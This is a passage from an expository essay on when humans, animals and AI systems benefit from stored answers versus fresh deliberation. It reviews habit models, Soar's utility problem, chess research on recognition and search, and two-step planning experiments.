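The less effort thinking takes, the more times a stored answer must be reused before storing it is worthwhile. But AI systems get far more uses out of each stored answer, because their developers can copy them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". A developer may train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips and then run each copy on a few dozen. Since every copy benefits from the training, the developer can justify spending far more on it than anyone could spend on educating one person.

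Rearranging the break-even rule shows how much this helps:

t > r + e + S/N

In the example with thinking at 20, a stored answer had to be used more than 900 times before caching was worthwhile. An expert who met the question once a week would need over 17 years to reach that number. A model with a million users who each ask the question once a year would reach it in about eight hours. With N at a million, S/N falls to 0.009, so caching is worthwhile whenever the figure for thinking is above 10.009.

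But copying can't push that threshold below 10, because r and e apply to every use. If a fresh answer takes little enough effort to work out, or a stored one is inaccurate enough, using the stored answer is a net loss each time, and a billion users only multiply that loss. An outdated belief also leads to more mistakes in a model than in one person, because the model repeats them in every conversation where the belief comes up.

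Copies also reduce staleness by using a stored answer more quickly. An expert takes 17 years to use it 900 times, and the world can change in that time. A model's copies can do so in a day, when little will have changed since the answer was stored. So e may be lower for the model, at least if the developer updates it often.

Copying also affects which answers are worth storing. A doctor who sees a rare disease once in a career gains little from practising the response to it, but a model that answers questions from every hospital in a country may be asked about that disease daily. If developers follow the break-even rule, the model will store answers that no human expert would bother to memorise, though it may still work out from scratch some things that a particular expert does by habit.

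### What else the agent could be doing

For an animal, the cost of thinking depends on what the animal could gain in the same time, whereas so far we have treated it as fixed. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) builds a theory of habit on this idea. In its model, an animal has a habitual system, which stores an estimate of how good each action is, and a goal-directed system, which works out what each action would lead to. The habitual system also tracks how uncertain its estimates are.

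The animal deliberates about an action only if:

VPI > R × τ

VPI is the value of perfect information, which is how much the choice would improve on average if the animal knew exactly how good that action was. R is the average reward it has been earning per second, and τ is the number of seconds that deliberation takes. The right-hand side is the opportunity cost. Stopping to think for τ seconds delays all the animal's later rewards by τ seconds, so over a long life it loses about R × τ in reward.

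Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 4 or 12 with equal odds. B is worth 8 on average, so without further thought the agent takes A. If it found out that B was worth 4, it would still take A and gain nothing. If it found out that B was worth 12, it would switch and gain 2. The two cases are equally likely, so knowing B's value is worth 1 on average.

If an agent earns an average reward of 1 per second and deliberating for two seconds would gain it 1, it gives up 2 by deliberating, so it should rely on its stored estimates. If the agent were ten times faster, the same thinking would take 0.2 seconds and it would give up only 0.2, so it should deliberate. But if it uses its speed to take on ten times as many decisions of the same size, its average reward rises to 10 per second. It then gives up 2 again by thinking for 0.2 seconds, so it should go back to its stored estimates.

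Speed alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should use a stored answer. A chess program with only one game to play loses nothing by thinking until its clock runs down, but a program with a queue of paying customers loses the revenue the next customer would have brought in. A developer can add another chip so that nobody has to wait, but that costs money too. The example also assumes that the agent has enough further decisions of equal value to make. If those decisions were worth less and raised the average only to 4 per second, 0.2 seconds of thinking would use time worth 0.8, and the agent should still deliberate.

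Keramati and colleagues used the rule to explain a well-known finding about rats, first reported by the psychologist Adams. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. After moderate training, the rat presses much less, but after long training it keeps pressing, even though no food comes and it no longer wants any. The model reproduced both results in a simulation, the first after 40 rounds of training and the second after 240. It stopped deliberating after roughly 100 rounds, once its stored estimates were so clear that further deliberation could hardly change the choice.

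Long training doesn't always have this effect, so practice alone can't explain habits. When rats could choose between two levers that led to different but equally attractive foods, they remained sensitive to a change in one of the foods even after long training. The rule explains this too, since an animal that can't tell which of two options is better always has something to gain from thinking. This is good support for the rule, though the model's creators knew both results when they built it. They also predicted, though nobody had tested it at the time, that the choice between the levers should become a habit if one food is clearly better than the other.

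The inequality contains no term for working memory. Keramati and colleagues list limited working memory as a separate possible reason for habits, along with the energy that deliberation uses and the difficulty of thinking about more than one thing at a time. Under the rule, an animal with unlimited working memory would still form habits as long as its thinking took time.

Their goal-directed system also depends on the habitual one. It searches three steps ahead and uses the habitual system's stored estimates for everything beyond, an arrangement later researchers developed under the name plan-until-habit. The uncertainty of those estimates also determines whether the animal deliberates at all. An agent with no stored estimates would have no quick way to tell which decisions were worth deliberating about.

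### Time costs and memory costs in people

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, tested the opportunity cost of thinking in people. In one experiment, 97 participants learned which of four keys went with each of four pictures, and the right key usually earned a reward. They then had three minutes per round to earn as much as they could. In some rounds the next picture appeared immediately, and in others it appeared after a pause of up to two seconds. A slow answer loses more reward when there is no pause, because the person could already be earning from the next picture.

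As the theory predicts, when the pictures followed one another without a pause, people matched the key to the picture less closely and relied more on keys they pressed often regardless of the picture. Their answers were worse on average, but they could give more of them.

However, in all four experiments that Liu and colleagues analysed, people matched keys to pictures less closely than they should have if they were only trying to save time. This was true even in an experiment where every trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds, so answering quickly saved no time. Liu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the mental effort of memorising which key goes with which picture. In the model that fitted best, each further bit of detail took more effort than the one before.

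So people appear to be limited by both time and memory, and each view is right about one of these limits. In this case, the memory needed to store detailed rules pushed people towards cruder ones. An AI system that could store detailed rules easily would not have that reason to use crude ones, and might well cache more than people do.

### How quickly search outruns hardware

Faster hardware makes each step of thinking cheaper, but even a chess player who considers only four moves at every turn needs a thousandfold gain in speed to look five turns further ahead. A program that considers every legal move gains less. A typical position offers about 35 moves, each with about 35 replies, so the program must examine roughly 35^d positions to look d turns ahead. With a thousand times the computing, it can look further ahead by:

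log(1,000) / log(35) ≈ 1.9 turns

That is about one extra move for each player. A program can do better by skipping lines of play that can't affect its choice. With ideal pruning of this kind, the number of positions grows only as the square root of 35^d, and the same thousandfold increase adds about four turns.

A chess game in which each side makes 40 moves has 80 turns. More computing would let a program search further ahead, but no realistic increase would let it search all the way to the end, so it would still need stored judgement to score the positions where its search stops.

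Some problems don't branch in this way. Adding up a column of figures takes twice as long for twice as many figures, so a thousandfold increase in speed makes it almost instant and removes the need to memorise sums. The case for stored judgement is therefore strongest where each choice opens up many others, as in most long-term planning. The calculation also assumes that a program searches everything equally. A program that can judge well which moves deserve attention gets far more out of the same computing, but it then relies on stored judgement to guide the search as well as to end it.

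### When recall costs more than thinking

Early AI programs tested this view directly, because they formed chunks without having a small human working memory. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) simulated a task in which a person sees ten lights, some of them on, and presses the matching buttons. The program first handled the lights separately, then learned to treat familiar groups as one pattern. Each trial took 13 steps plus 31 for every pattern, so a display took 168 steps when it needed five patterns and 44 once a single pattern covered it. The program improved with practice along the same kind of curve as people do.

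Rosenbloom and Newell say that chunks work because they "assist in overcoming a bottleneck". Their program could pursue only one instance of each goal at a time, which limited how fast it worked through the patterns. This bottleneck was unrelated to the size of working memory, so the result is evidence that chunking can benefit a machine just by making it faster.

They built their next program, Soar, with John Laird, and meant it to be capable of general intelligence. Its knowledge consisted of rules specifying what to do under given conditions. When no rule determined what to do next, Soar created a subgoal, solved it by search, and stored the result as a new rule, also called a chunk. The next time the same conditions arose, the rule supplied the answer at once. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) describes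 this as "a form of goal-based caching".

Learning chunks didn't always save Soar time. Tambe and colleagues measured Soar on eight tasks before and after it had learned chunks. Chunks reduced the number of steps in every task, by a factor of between 5 and 14. Four tasks ran five to ten times faster overall. The other four ran slower, one of them by only about one per cent. The worst was a magic-square puzzle, which took four times as long. Soar needed fewer than a sixth as many steps to solve it, but each step took about 25 times as long.

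Soar spent the time checking whether the chunks applied. For example, a rule might be that two places are connected if a path of several links runs between them. To find out whether the rule applies, Soar has to try the possible paths. If every place has five links, there are 25 paths of two links and 3,125 of five. The search that the chunk was supposed to replace now happened during recall.

AI researchers call the general difficulty the utility problem. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state a requirement much like the break-even rule. The benefits of a learned rule over all its uses must outweigh the time spent checking whether it applies. Many of those checks find that the rule doesn't apply, so a rule can take up time even on problems where it doesn't help. Nearly forty years later, the same problem affects the agents of Ming and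 colleagues. The model has to read the list of available programs before every task, so each program adds a little work to every task. Their system removes idle programs from the list for this reason.

The utility problem rules out the simplest version of the cost view, that an agent should store whatever it has worked out. It is a weaker objection to the break-even rule, which already allows r to exceed t. Expensive chunks were also rare. Tambe and colleagues found only the four slow tasks among several dozen in the history of Soar. They fixed the problem by limiting what a rule could express, so that the time needed to check it grew only in proportion to its length. Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the cost of learned rules*, later treated expensive rules as an avoidable defect in how such programs learn.

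Modern AI models avoid much of the problem because they don't store their learned judgement as a list of rules. A language model of a given size does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token however much it learned in training, so learning one more pattern doesn't add to the arithmetic needed for recall. But if the developer needs a larger model to hold more knowledge, that model will usually do more arithmetic for every token, including those for which the extra knowledge is useless.

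### Facts that thinking can't supply

The discussion so far applies only to answers that an agent could work out again. Anyone who forgets 7 × 8 can recover it by adding, but no amount of reasoning will tell a doctor that a particular patient is allergic to penicillin. The allergy is a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, and an agent must either store it or look it up. Reducing the time and effort that deliberation takes doesn't weaken the case for storing such facts.

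An agent that cached no conclusions would still need a large memory, because deliberation also uses such facts. The goal-directed system in the model of Keramati and colleagues must have learned what each action leads to and how rewarding the results are. Heckerman and colleagues compare two diagnostic machines, and even the one that calculates everything on the spot has to store how strongly each symptom points to the disease.

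The alternative to storing a contingent fact is looking it up again. The break-even rule still applies, with t as the time or effort the look-up takes. It makes sense to remember the layout of a railway network, which rarely changes, but to check today's departures. An AI system with a fast connection to reliable records could rely on look-up for much more than a person can. One that had to act where it couldn't check anything would have to store the facts it needed.

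Much of what experts know lies between these two kinds. An experienced doctor's sense that a patient is about to get worse sums up hundreds of earlier cases. The doctor could in principle derive it again from the records of those cases, if anyone kept them, but not from general principles. In chess, by contrast, the rules fit on a page and every sound judgement about a position follows from them. Chess and similar games are therefore unusually favourable cases for replacing storage with computing, and a machine that didn't need stored judgement in those games might still need it in medicine or business.

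The belief that money is worth having also combines facts with a conclusion. An agent has to learn what money can buy, because that is a contingent fact. It can then work out afresh each time whether more money would help with its current goal, if it thinks the answer is worth the effort of checking.

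## Whether expert skill replaces deliberation or deepens it

Experts may use stored patterns to extend their thinking as well as to replace it. A chess master who sees at once that only two moves deserve attention can play one of them immediately, or can spend ten minutes following those two and ignoring the rest. The argument that AI systems need fewer stored answers than people because they can think more depends on the assumption that a stored answer replaces thinking.

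Chess researchers have long disagreed about whether skill depends more on perception or on search. De Groot thought perception mattered more. Gobet recalls de Groot's claim that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. In 1985 the psychologist Dennis Holding argued that chess skill came from search, general knowledge and the evaluation of positions, as in the chess computers of the time, and denied that pattern recognition was important.

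If stored patterns mainly replace deliberation, players should look ahead less as they improve, and experts should lose little when they have to hurry. If patterns mainly make deliberation more productive, players should look further ahead as they improve, and extra time should widen the gap between strong and weak players.

### Patterns inside the search

Simon and his colleagues always thought that chess masters look ahead as well as recognise patterns. In their account, a player recognises patterns in the position on the board, imagines a move they suggest, and then recognises patterns in the imagined position, which suggest the next move.

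Template theory, the revision of the chunk account introduced earlier, describes this in more detail. The template, or enlarged chunk, for a common opening might fix the places of a dozen pieces and leave slots for a bishop and a rook whose positions vary. Filling in the slots takes the player much less time than learning a new chunk.

Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, lists three ways templates may help a player look ahead. They let the player store new information in long-term memory quickly. They also let the player think in terms of kinds of position as well as single moves. Finally, they repair the player's mental image of the board, which fades and becomes confused as the player imagines moving pieces. A chess program wouldn't need the third kind of help, because its record of a position doesn't fade, but it would still have to choose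 which moves to examine.

Gobet built these ideas into a computer model called SEARCH, which combines pattern recognition, looking ahead and mental imagery. The model assigns a time to each mental operation and makes imagined positions fuzzy. In SEARCH, stored patterns affect the depth of search in two opposite ways. They bring moves to mind automatically, so the player spends less time on bad ones and can look further ahead. But they also supply evaluations, and a player who already knows that a position is winning doesn't need to look beyond it.

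Suppose a player has time to examine 1,024 positions at the far end of a search. If they consider four moves at every turn, they can look five turns ahead, since 4^5 = 1,024. If familiar patterns narrow the choice to two moves, they can look ten turns ahead, since 2^10 = 1,024. But if they can also judge positions reliably after only three turns, they need to examine just eight, and the search can be both shorter and better.

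In Gobet's simulations the first effect slightly outweighed the second. Average search depth rose with skill as a power function, which fits the modest differences researchers had found among chess players. In a version with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, 62 per cent of the moves the model considered came from templates, 23 per cent from smaller chunks and 15 per cent from general rules of thumb. These figures describe only the model, because nobody can count the sources of a real grandmaster's ideas this way. The simulations show that one theory can treat stored patterns as the main source of moves and still predict that better players look further ahead.

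### Planning first and habit afterwards

Outside chess, researchers have studied plan-until-habit, the simpler mix of looking ahead and stored estimates from the model of animal habits described earlier. It gives an action this value:

value of an action = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1) + γ^k × stored value

Here k is the number of steps the agent plans, and each r is the reward it expects at one of those steps. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. The stored value summarizes how well things have gone in the past from the point where planning stops. If k is 0, the agent acts purely from habit. If k is large enough to reach the end of the task, the agent relies only on planning and doesn't use the stored value.

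A driver uses this method by working out that the next two stretches of road will take five and four minutes, and adding the 20 minutes that the rest of the journey usually takes. The estimate will be wrong if roadworks have made the 20 minutes out of date, and planning further ahead would reduce that risk.

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people do this. Thirty students played a three-stage game. They first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one of two further pairs 70 per cent of the time and to the other pair otherwise. Their choice from that pair led, with the same odds, to one of four final pictures, only one of which carried a reward. The reward stayed in place for about five rounds and then moved to another final picture.

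The strategies differ in what a player does after winning. Consider someone who reached the reward by a common first step and a rare second one. A full planner works out that the other starting picture is a more reliable way to reach the same final picture, and switches. A player who plans only one step ahead has merely learned that the second pair of pictures turned out well, and so repeats the choice that usually leads there. After a win, the strategies favour these first choices:

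| Steps that led to the reward | Full planning | Plan-until-habit | Pure habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Common, then rare | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Rare, then common | switch | switch | repeat |
| Rare, then rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

Half of the students had two seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit explained the first choices best, and adding pure habit did not improve the explanation. The hurried group relied more on plan-until-habit and less on full planning. The evidence for this shift was uneven. The direct comparison found the extra reliance on plan-until-habit only after rewarded rounds, but a statistical model of all the choices together supported the shift.

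Under time pressure, then, people kept planning but turned to stored values sooner. Those values made their short plans useful. The first step of this game never brings a reward, so a player who looked one step ahead without stored values would have found the two starting pictures equally good. Students who planned all the way to the end didn't need stored values for their first choice. The game was short enough for deliberation to replace stored values completely, which is impossible in chess.

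### Grandmasters in a hurry

Simultaneous chess also limits how long experts can think about each move. In *The roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) examined Garry Kasparov's simultaneous matches against national teams of four to eight players. Against six players, he could spend on average only a sixth of his time on each board. His opponents included grandmasters, yet he played only slightly below his usual rating. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition plays a much larger part than looking ahead at this level.

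Gobet later added four more matches and put Kasparov's median performance at 2,682 Elo. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) gives nearly the same figure, 2,684, as the average rating of the leading grandmasters at the 1996 Monaco tournament. So Kasparov could play half a dozen strong opponents at once and still perform like an elite player facing only one. However, his results varied a good deal, and the middle half of them spanned about 200 points.

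Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, pattern recognition, and forward search*, questioned this conclusion using a larger set of games. They compared how 23 grandmasters played in hundreds of classical, rapid and blindfold games. The players had about three minutes a move in classical games and less than 30 seconds in rapid games. In blindfold games, they played at about the rapid pace without seeing the pieces. A chess program counted blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one it could find.

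Chabris and Hearst found that grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The difference between classical and rapid games was statistically significant, but the one between rapid and blindfold games was not. The researchers concluded that recognition and looking ahead both seem important, and that arguing about which one dominates may be fruitless.

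Gobet replied that the same figures support recognition as the key to the players' skill. With less than a sixth of the time, they made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, and he thought the increase would have been larger if search were the key. He also objected to using blunders as a measure, because top players lose more games through accumulated small errors than through blunders.

But a sixfold cut in time is less drastic for a searcher than it sounds. Because positions multiply with every turn, a player who considers four moves each time loses only:

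log(6) / log(4) ≈ 1.3 turns

A player who relied mainly on search would therefore still see almost as far ahead, and might make only slightly more blunders. The same applies to Kasparov's matches. We should expect a small loss of quality if players choose moves mainly by recognition, but also if they rely mainly on search and its benefits grow slowly with time.

Blindfold games provide different evidence, because the players have to keep the board in mind while they look ahead. Jeremic and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger chess program and added later tournaments. The table gives blunders per 1,000 moves.

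| Games and analysis | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s games, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| Monaco 1993–1998, Jeremic and colleagues | – | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| Monaco 2002–2007, Jeremic and colleagues | – | 5.84 | 8.42 |

In the later tournaments, players made 44 per cent more blunders when they couldn't see the board, a clearly significant difference. Templates evidently don't fully make up for the fading and confusion of mental images, even in the world's best players. Still, one blunder in about 120 moves is very few for someone playing quickly without seeing the pieces.

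Blitz chess, in which each player may have only five minutes for the whole game, has seemed to be a purer test of recognition than slow chess. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* reasons that if fast processes account for most of chess skill, the people who play blitz well should also play slow chess well. The two abilities are closely related. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) objects that treating this as evidence for recognition assumes blitz players have little or no time to calculate. Its full title says that calculation accuracy "increases with expertise", so strong players may win fast games partly because they calculate better.

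### Who gains from extra time

A better test compares strong and weak players at different speeds. If strong players rely mainly on recognition, time pressure should hurt them less than it hurts weaker players. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, examined games between players of various strengths on an internet chess server, as well as world championship matches. In both, the skill difference between two players predicted the result less well as the time limits got tighter. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

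If stored patterns simply replaced deliberation, we would expect the opposite. But a fast clock can also narrow the gap between players for other reasons. When everyone is rushing, careless mistakes and expired clocks decide more games, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

More recent work on internet chess seems at first to contradict this result. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) chose two positions that had come up in thousands of games at different speeds. In one, a chess program picked the same move whether it looked one turn ahead or fifteen, so looking further ahead had no benefit. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

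Players with more time on the clock thought for longer, especially in the second position, and the extra time led to better moves only in that position. Weaker players improved the most. Stronger players also improved, but they already played quite good moves there in the fastest games, so their knowledge largely replaced deliberation in that position.

Both results can be right. A position that is hard for a weak player may be easy for a strong one, who then gains little from thinking longer. But a whole game between strong players contains many positions that are hard even for them. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players complex positions of this kind, and the stronger players looked further ahead, searched faster and considered more positions. The strong masters' search figures were sometimes ten times as high as those in earlier studies, which had greatly underestimated how much experts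 can search. When the same players had at most ten seconds to decide, they behaved as recognition theories predict. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that knowledge supports both extensive search and quick evaluation, and that players use whichever the task demands.

Experts also seem to know when searching is worthwhile. Russek and colleagues (2025) found that chess players think longer in positions where more computation would improve the move. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which stronger players showed this tendency more.

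### Practice at four-in-a-row

Comparisons between masters and amateurs can't show how one person's deliberation changes over time. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore trained people at a game that was new to them. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

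To measure how far ahead people looked, the researchers fitted a computer model to their moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and by noting whose pieces are nearer the centre. Leaving aside random noise and an extra weight for the player whose turn it is, the score is:

V = sum of weight × (own patterns − opponent's patterns)

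The model then extends the line of play that looks best for both sides, scores the new positions, drops moves that look much worse than the best one, and repeats this until it stops at random. Before each search, it ignores some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers fit the model to a person's moves to estimate how far ahead that person plans, how often they overlook patterns and how well they evaluate positions.

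In a separate group of 40 people, the model correctly predicted about 41 per cent of moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. The squares it examined resembled those players looked at, and observers who knew the game could tell its play from human play only 55 per cent of the time. Versions that didn't look ahead, or that never overlooked a pattern, predicted people's moves less well.

In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions, for about three and a half hours altogether. Their ratings rose by 90 Elo points from the first session to the last. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns. Evaluation quality fell slightly, which lost the players about 7 points. These effects add up to about 75 points, so the model leaves about 15 unexplained.

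By the model's estimate, people were planning about one move further ahead by the last session. They were also playing slightly faster, so the extra depth didn't come from taking more time. The absolute depth, estimated at four to six moves, is less certain because it is higher than players reported, and a version of the model with a more sensible rule for when to stop looking ahead gives lower figures. Estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of such rules.

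A memory test suggests how people came to plan further ahead in less time. Nineteen trained players and 19 beginners each saw positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them, much as in Chase and Simon's experiments. The trained players were better at reproducing the patterns that matter in the game. In one position, 84 per cent of them correctly rebuilt a row of three, compared with 42 per cent of the beginners. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose that practice sharpens people's perception of such patterns, which lets them evaluate more positions per second and so plan further ahead. If so, the 46 points from attention also come partly from better recognition.

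Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but they played no better. The model's estimates suggest that they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit. This explanation relies on the same model that supplied the estimates of depth, and the experiment was a mild test because people used only a fraction of the time available. The results still fit the idea that deliberation is of limited use to players who misread the positions they imagine.

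The researchers then analysed games by 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 times. They also planned further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns as they gained experience. Unlike the laboratory volunteers, the app users got better at evaluating positions too, but they had started from a lower level. The volunteers may have had nothing left to learn about evaluation, since the patterns that matter in this game are few and fairly obvious.

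That is one reason for caution about extending the finding to chess, where many important patterns are hard to discover without years of study. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023), critics of Holding, welcome the study as a contribution to the debate over recognition and search. They accept that players searched more deeply as they improved, but describe the game used in the study as relatively simple. A player has little to store in such a game, so most of the improvement has to come from somewhere else.

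The length of training also matters. The volunteers had played for a few hours and the app users for about 100 games, while chess masters have practised for years. Practice might deepen planning at first and replace it later, once a player has stored enough answers. Campitelli and Gobet's findings count against this, since their strong masters still searched more than weaker players after many years of practice. But that study compared different people, and those who become masters may have been better at looking ahead from the start. Nobody has followed the same players from their first game to mastery using a measure of planning as detailed as van Opheusden and colleagues' measure.

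### Finished answers and guides to thinking

Stored answers only partly replace deliberation in experts. Strong chess players in one-minute games find good moves that weaker players need more time to find, and Kasparov played like an elite grandmaster with a fraction of the usual time per board. But when a problem is hard and time allows, experts use their knowledge to search more than non-experts do.

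Whether an AI system could do without stored answers depends on how it would use them. A finished answer, such as the right reply in a familiar position, saves deliberation, so it becomes less valuable as deliberation takes less time and effort. Stored knowledge can also guide deliberation, for example by giving a sense of which moves deserve attention or which side is better, and an agent that deliberates more will use such guides more often.

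In plan-until-habit, an agent that has two options at every step and plans five steps ahead consults 32 stored values, one for each place where its planning stops. If it plans ten steps ahead, it consults 1,024. If the agent also discounts the future, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the weight of each stored value falls from 0.59 after five steps to 0.35 after ten. But a chess player cares just as much about a win in 40 moves as about a win in ten, so the judgement at the end of a line of play keeps its full weight until the search reaches the end of the game.

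Van Harreveld and colleagues also come close to testing whether the advantage of good stored judgement, G(C), shrinks as thinking time increases, as proposed earlier. In their data, the stronger player's advantage became more reliable with more time, as we would expect if stored judgement makes deliberation more productive. But the data don't measure G(C) cleanly, because stronger players may also be better at searching, and nobody can give a person a master's judgement and a beginner's ability to calculate. The range of thinking times was also narrow by machine standards, since going from a few seconds a move to a few minutes adds only a few turns of depth.

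## What happens to caching when human limits are tightened or loosened

A chess clock limits how long players can think but doesn't change their working memory. Psychologists can occupy part of working memory more directly, by giving people something else to remember while they make a decision. If people rely on stored answers because working memory is small, they should do so more when part of it is occupied and less when a task uses less of it.

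### How to tell planning from habit

Most tests of this idea use the two-step task, a shorter game similar to the three-stage one in which hurried students turned to stored values sooner. A player first chooses between two pictures, A and B. A leads to a blue pair of pictures 70 per cent of the time and to a green pair otherwise, and B does the reverse. The player then picks one picture from that pair and wins either some money or nothing. The chance of winning with each of the four final pictures drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so players have to keep learning.

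As in the longer game, habit and planning lead to different choices only after a rare step. If a player chooses A, reaches the green pair by a rare step and wins, they will tend to choose A again if they rely on habit. If they plan, they will tend to choose B, because it is more likely to lead back to the green pair.

Habit counts as caching here because the habitual system "caches values in a look-up table" (*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*). A planner also remembers where each first picture leads and how often each final picture has been giving a reward, but it works out what these facts imply for A and B each time.

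Researchers usually assume that people mix the two:

value of a first choice = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

A player who only plans has a w of 1, and one who relies only on stored values has a w of 0. Suppose the best green picture seems to win 60 per cent of the time and the best blue one 40 per cent. Planning then gives A a value of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and B a value of 0.54. If the recent win has left A with a stored value of 0.55 and B with 0.45, a player with a w of 0.5 still slightly prefers A (0.505 against 0.495), while a player with a w of 0.6 slightly prefers B. Researchers estimate a person's w by finding the one that best predicts their choices, and they find that most people use a mixture.

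### Occupying working memory

Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) combined this game with a demanding second task in *The Curse of Planning*. Two digits of different sizes flashed up during the first choice. At the end of the round, the player had to say which side had shown either the physically larger digit or the higher number. The higher number was usually displayed smaller, so players had to remember both facts while they chose.

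People relied more on habit in rounds with the digit task. Their reliance changed from one round to the next as the task came and went, too quickly for anyone to have built new habits. They must have been storing values all along and turned to them when planning became harder. So the experiment shows that people used stored answers more when their working memory was fuller, but it gives no evidence that they stored more.

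It also can't single out working memory, because remembering digits takes attention and effort as well.

### Whether planning was worth the effort

Another objection is that the game barely rewards planning. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players with 11 values of w, from pure habit to pure planning, and repeated this 1,000 times with different learning rates and amounts of randomness in the choices. The planners earned practically no more than the players who relied on habit. People who gave up planning when they had digits to remember may have been unable to plan, or they may just have been unwilling to work harder for almost no extra money.

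Kool and colleagues traced the problem to five features of the game and designed a version without them.

| Original game | Why planning gains so little | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning stay between 25 and 75 per cent | Two pictures differ by only about 17 percentage points on average | Payoffs range from −4 to +5 points |
| Chances drift slowly | Habit has time to catch up | Payoffs change faster |
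| Three first choices in ten lead to the less likely pair | A good plan often fails | Each choice always leads to the same place |
| Each second pair offers a choice | Either pair probably contains a good picture | Each place has a single payoff |
| A round ends in a win or nothing | One result carries little information | The result is the payoff itself |

In the improved game, players start each round with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. A planner who finds that the red planet gives high rewards will choose the ship that flies there, whichever pair appears. A player who acts from habit has to learn the value of each ship separately.

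Changing any one of the five features made little difference in the simulations, but changing all of them made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong. That figure is so large partly because the original link was almost zero. When 406 people then played one version of the game or the other, those with the improved version planned more. Both groups had ordinary working memories, so the extra planning must have come from the game.

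In a later experiment, Kool, Gershman and Cushman kept the rewards equal and made planning more complicated (*Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, 2018). Some rounds began with a choice of spaceship, and others with a choice of space station, which determined the ships on offer. People planned less when the extra stage required them to think further ahead. This fits theories in which people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. But an extra stage also takes up more working memory, so limited capacity would explain the result equally well.

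Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, come closer to separating the two. Their 140 students played the spaceship game in two halves. For one group, the starting pair changed in 80 per cent of the early rounds, so it helped to apply what they had learned from one pair to the other. For the other group, the same pair usually came back, and repeating whatever had worked was nearly as good as planning. In the second half, which was identical for both groups, the pair changed half the time. The first group still planned more, though the difference was modest.

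Everyone faced the same demands in the second half, so a difference in free working memory is an unlikely explanation unless practice had made planning less demanding for the first group. Economides and colleagues' experiment shows that practice could have had this effect.

### Practice at planning

In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) tested whether the digits would still disrupt planning in people who knew the game well. Participants played the original two-step game on three consecutive days. One group of 22 had the digits in some blocks of rounds every day. Another group of 23 played 256 rounds a day without the digits on the first two days and had them only on the third.

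On the first day, the digits lowered w by 0.12, consistent with Otto and colleagues' result. In the group that first saw the digits after two days of practice, the digits had no detectable effect on w. In the group that had them every day, w on the rounds with digits rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third.

Each group's results make up for a weakness in the other's. The people who had digits every day also got better at remembering them, from 82 per cent correct to nearly 90, so the second task may have come to take up less working memory. That can't explain the results of the other group, who were new to the digits on the third day and got 83 per cent right. Finding no difference among 23 people is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the steady rise in the first group.

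Planning had become automatic by the usual test, since people could do it while doing something else that occupied their minds. But these players could not have relied for long on remembered answers of the kind in Logan's theory, because the best choice kept changing as the odds drifted. The layout of the game stayed the same, so they could memorize which picture usually led where. This fixed structure fits Shiffrin and Schneider's finding that automatization depends on consistency.

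The kind of practice may explain why it had the opposite effect on rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Economides and colleagues point out that the rats had practised one action with one reward, whereas the volunteers in their own study had practised a set of relationships in which the rewards kept changing. Repeating a fixed answer encourages people and animals to store it, but practice with a fixed structure and changing answers may make it easier to work the answers out. An expert who answers fluently therefore isn't necessarily recalling a stored answer.

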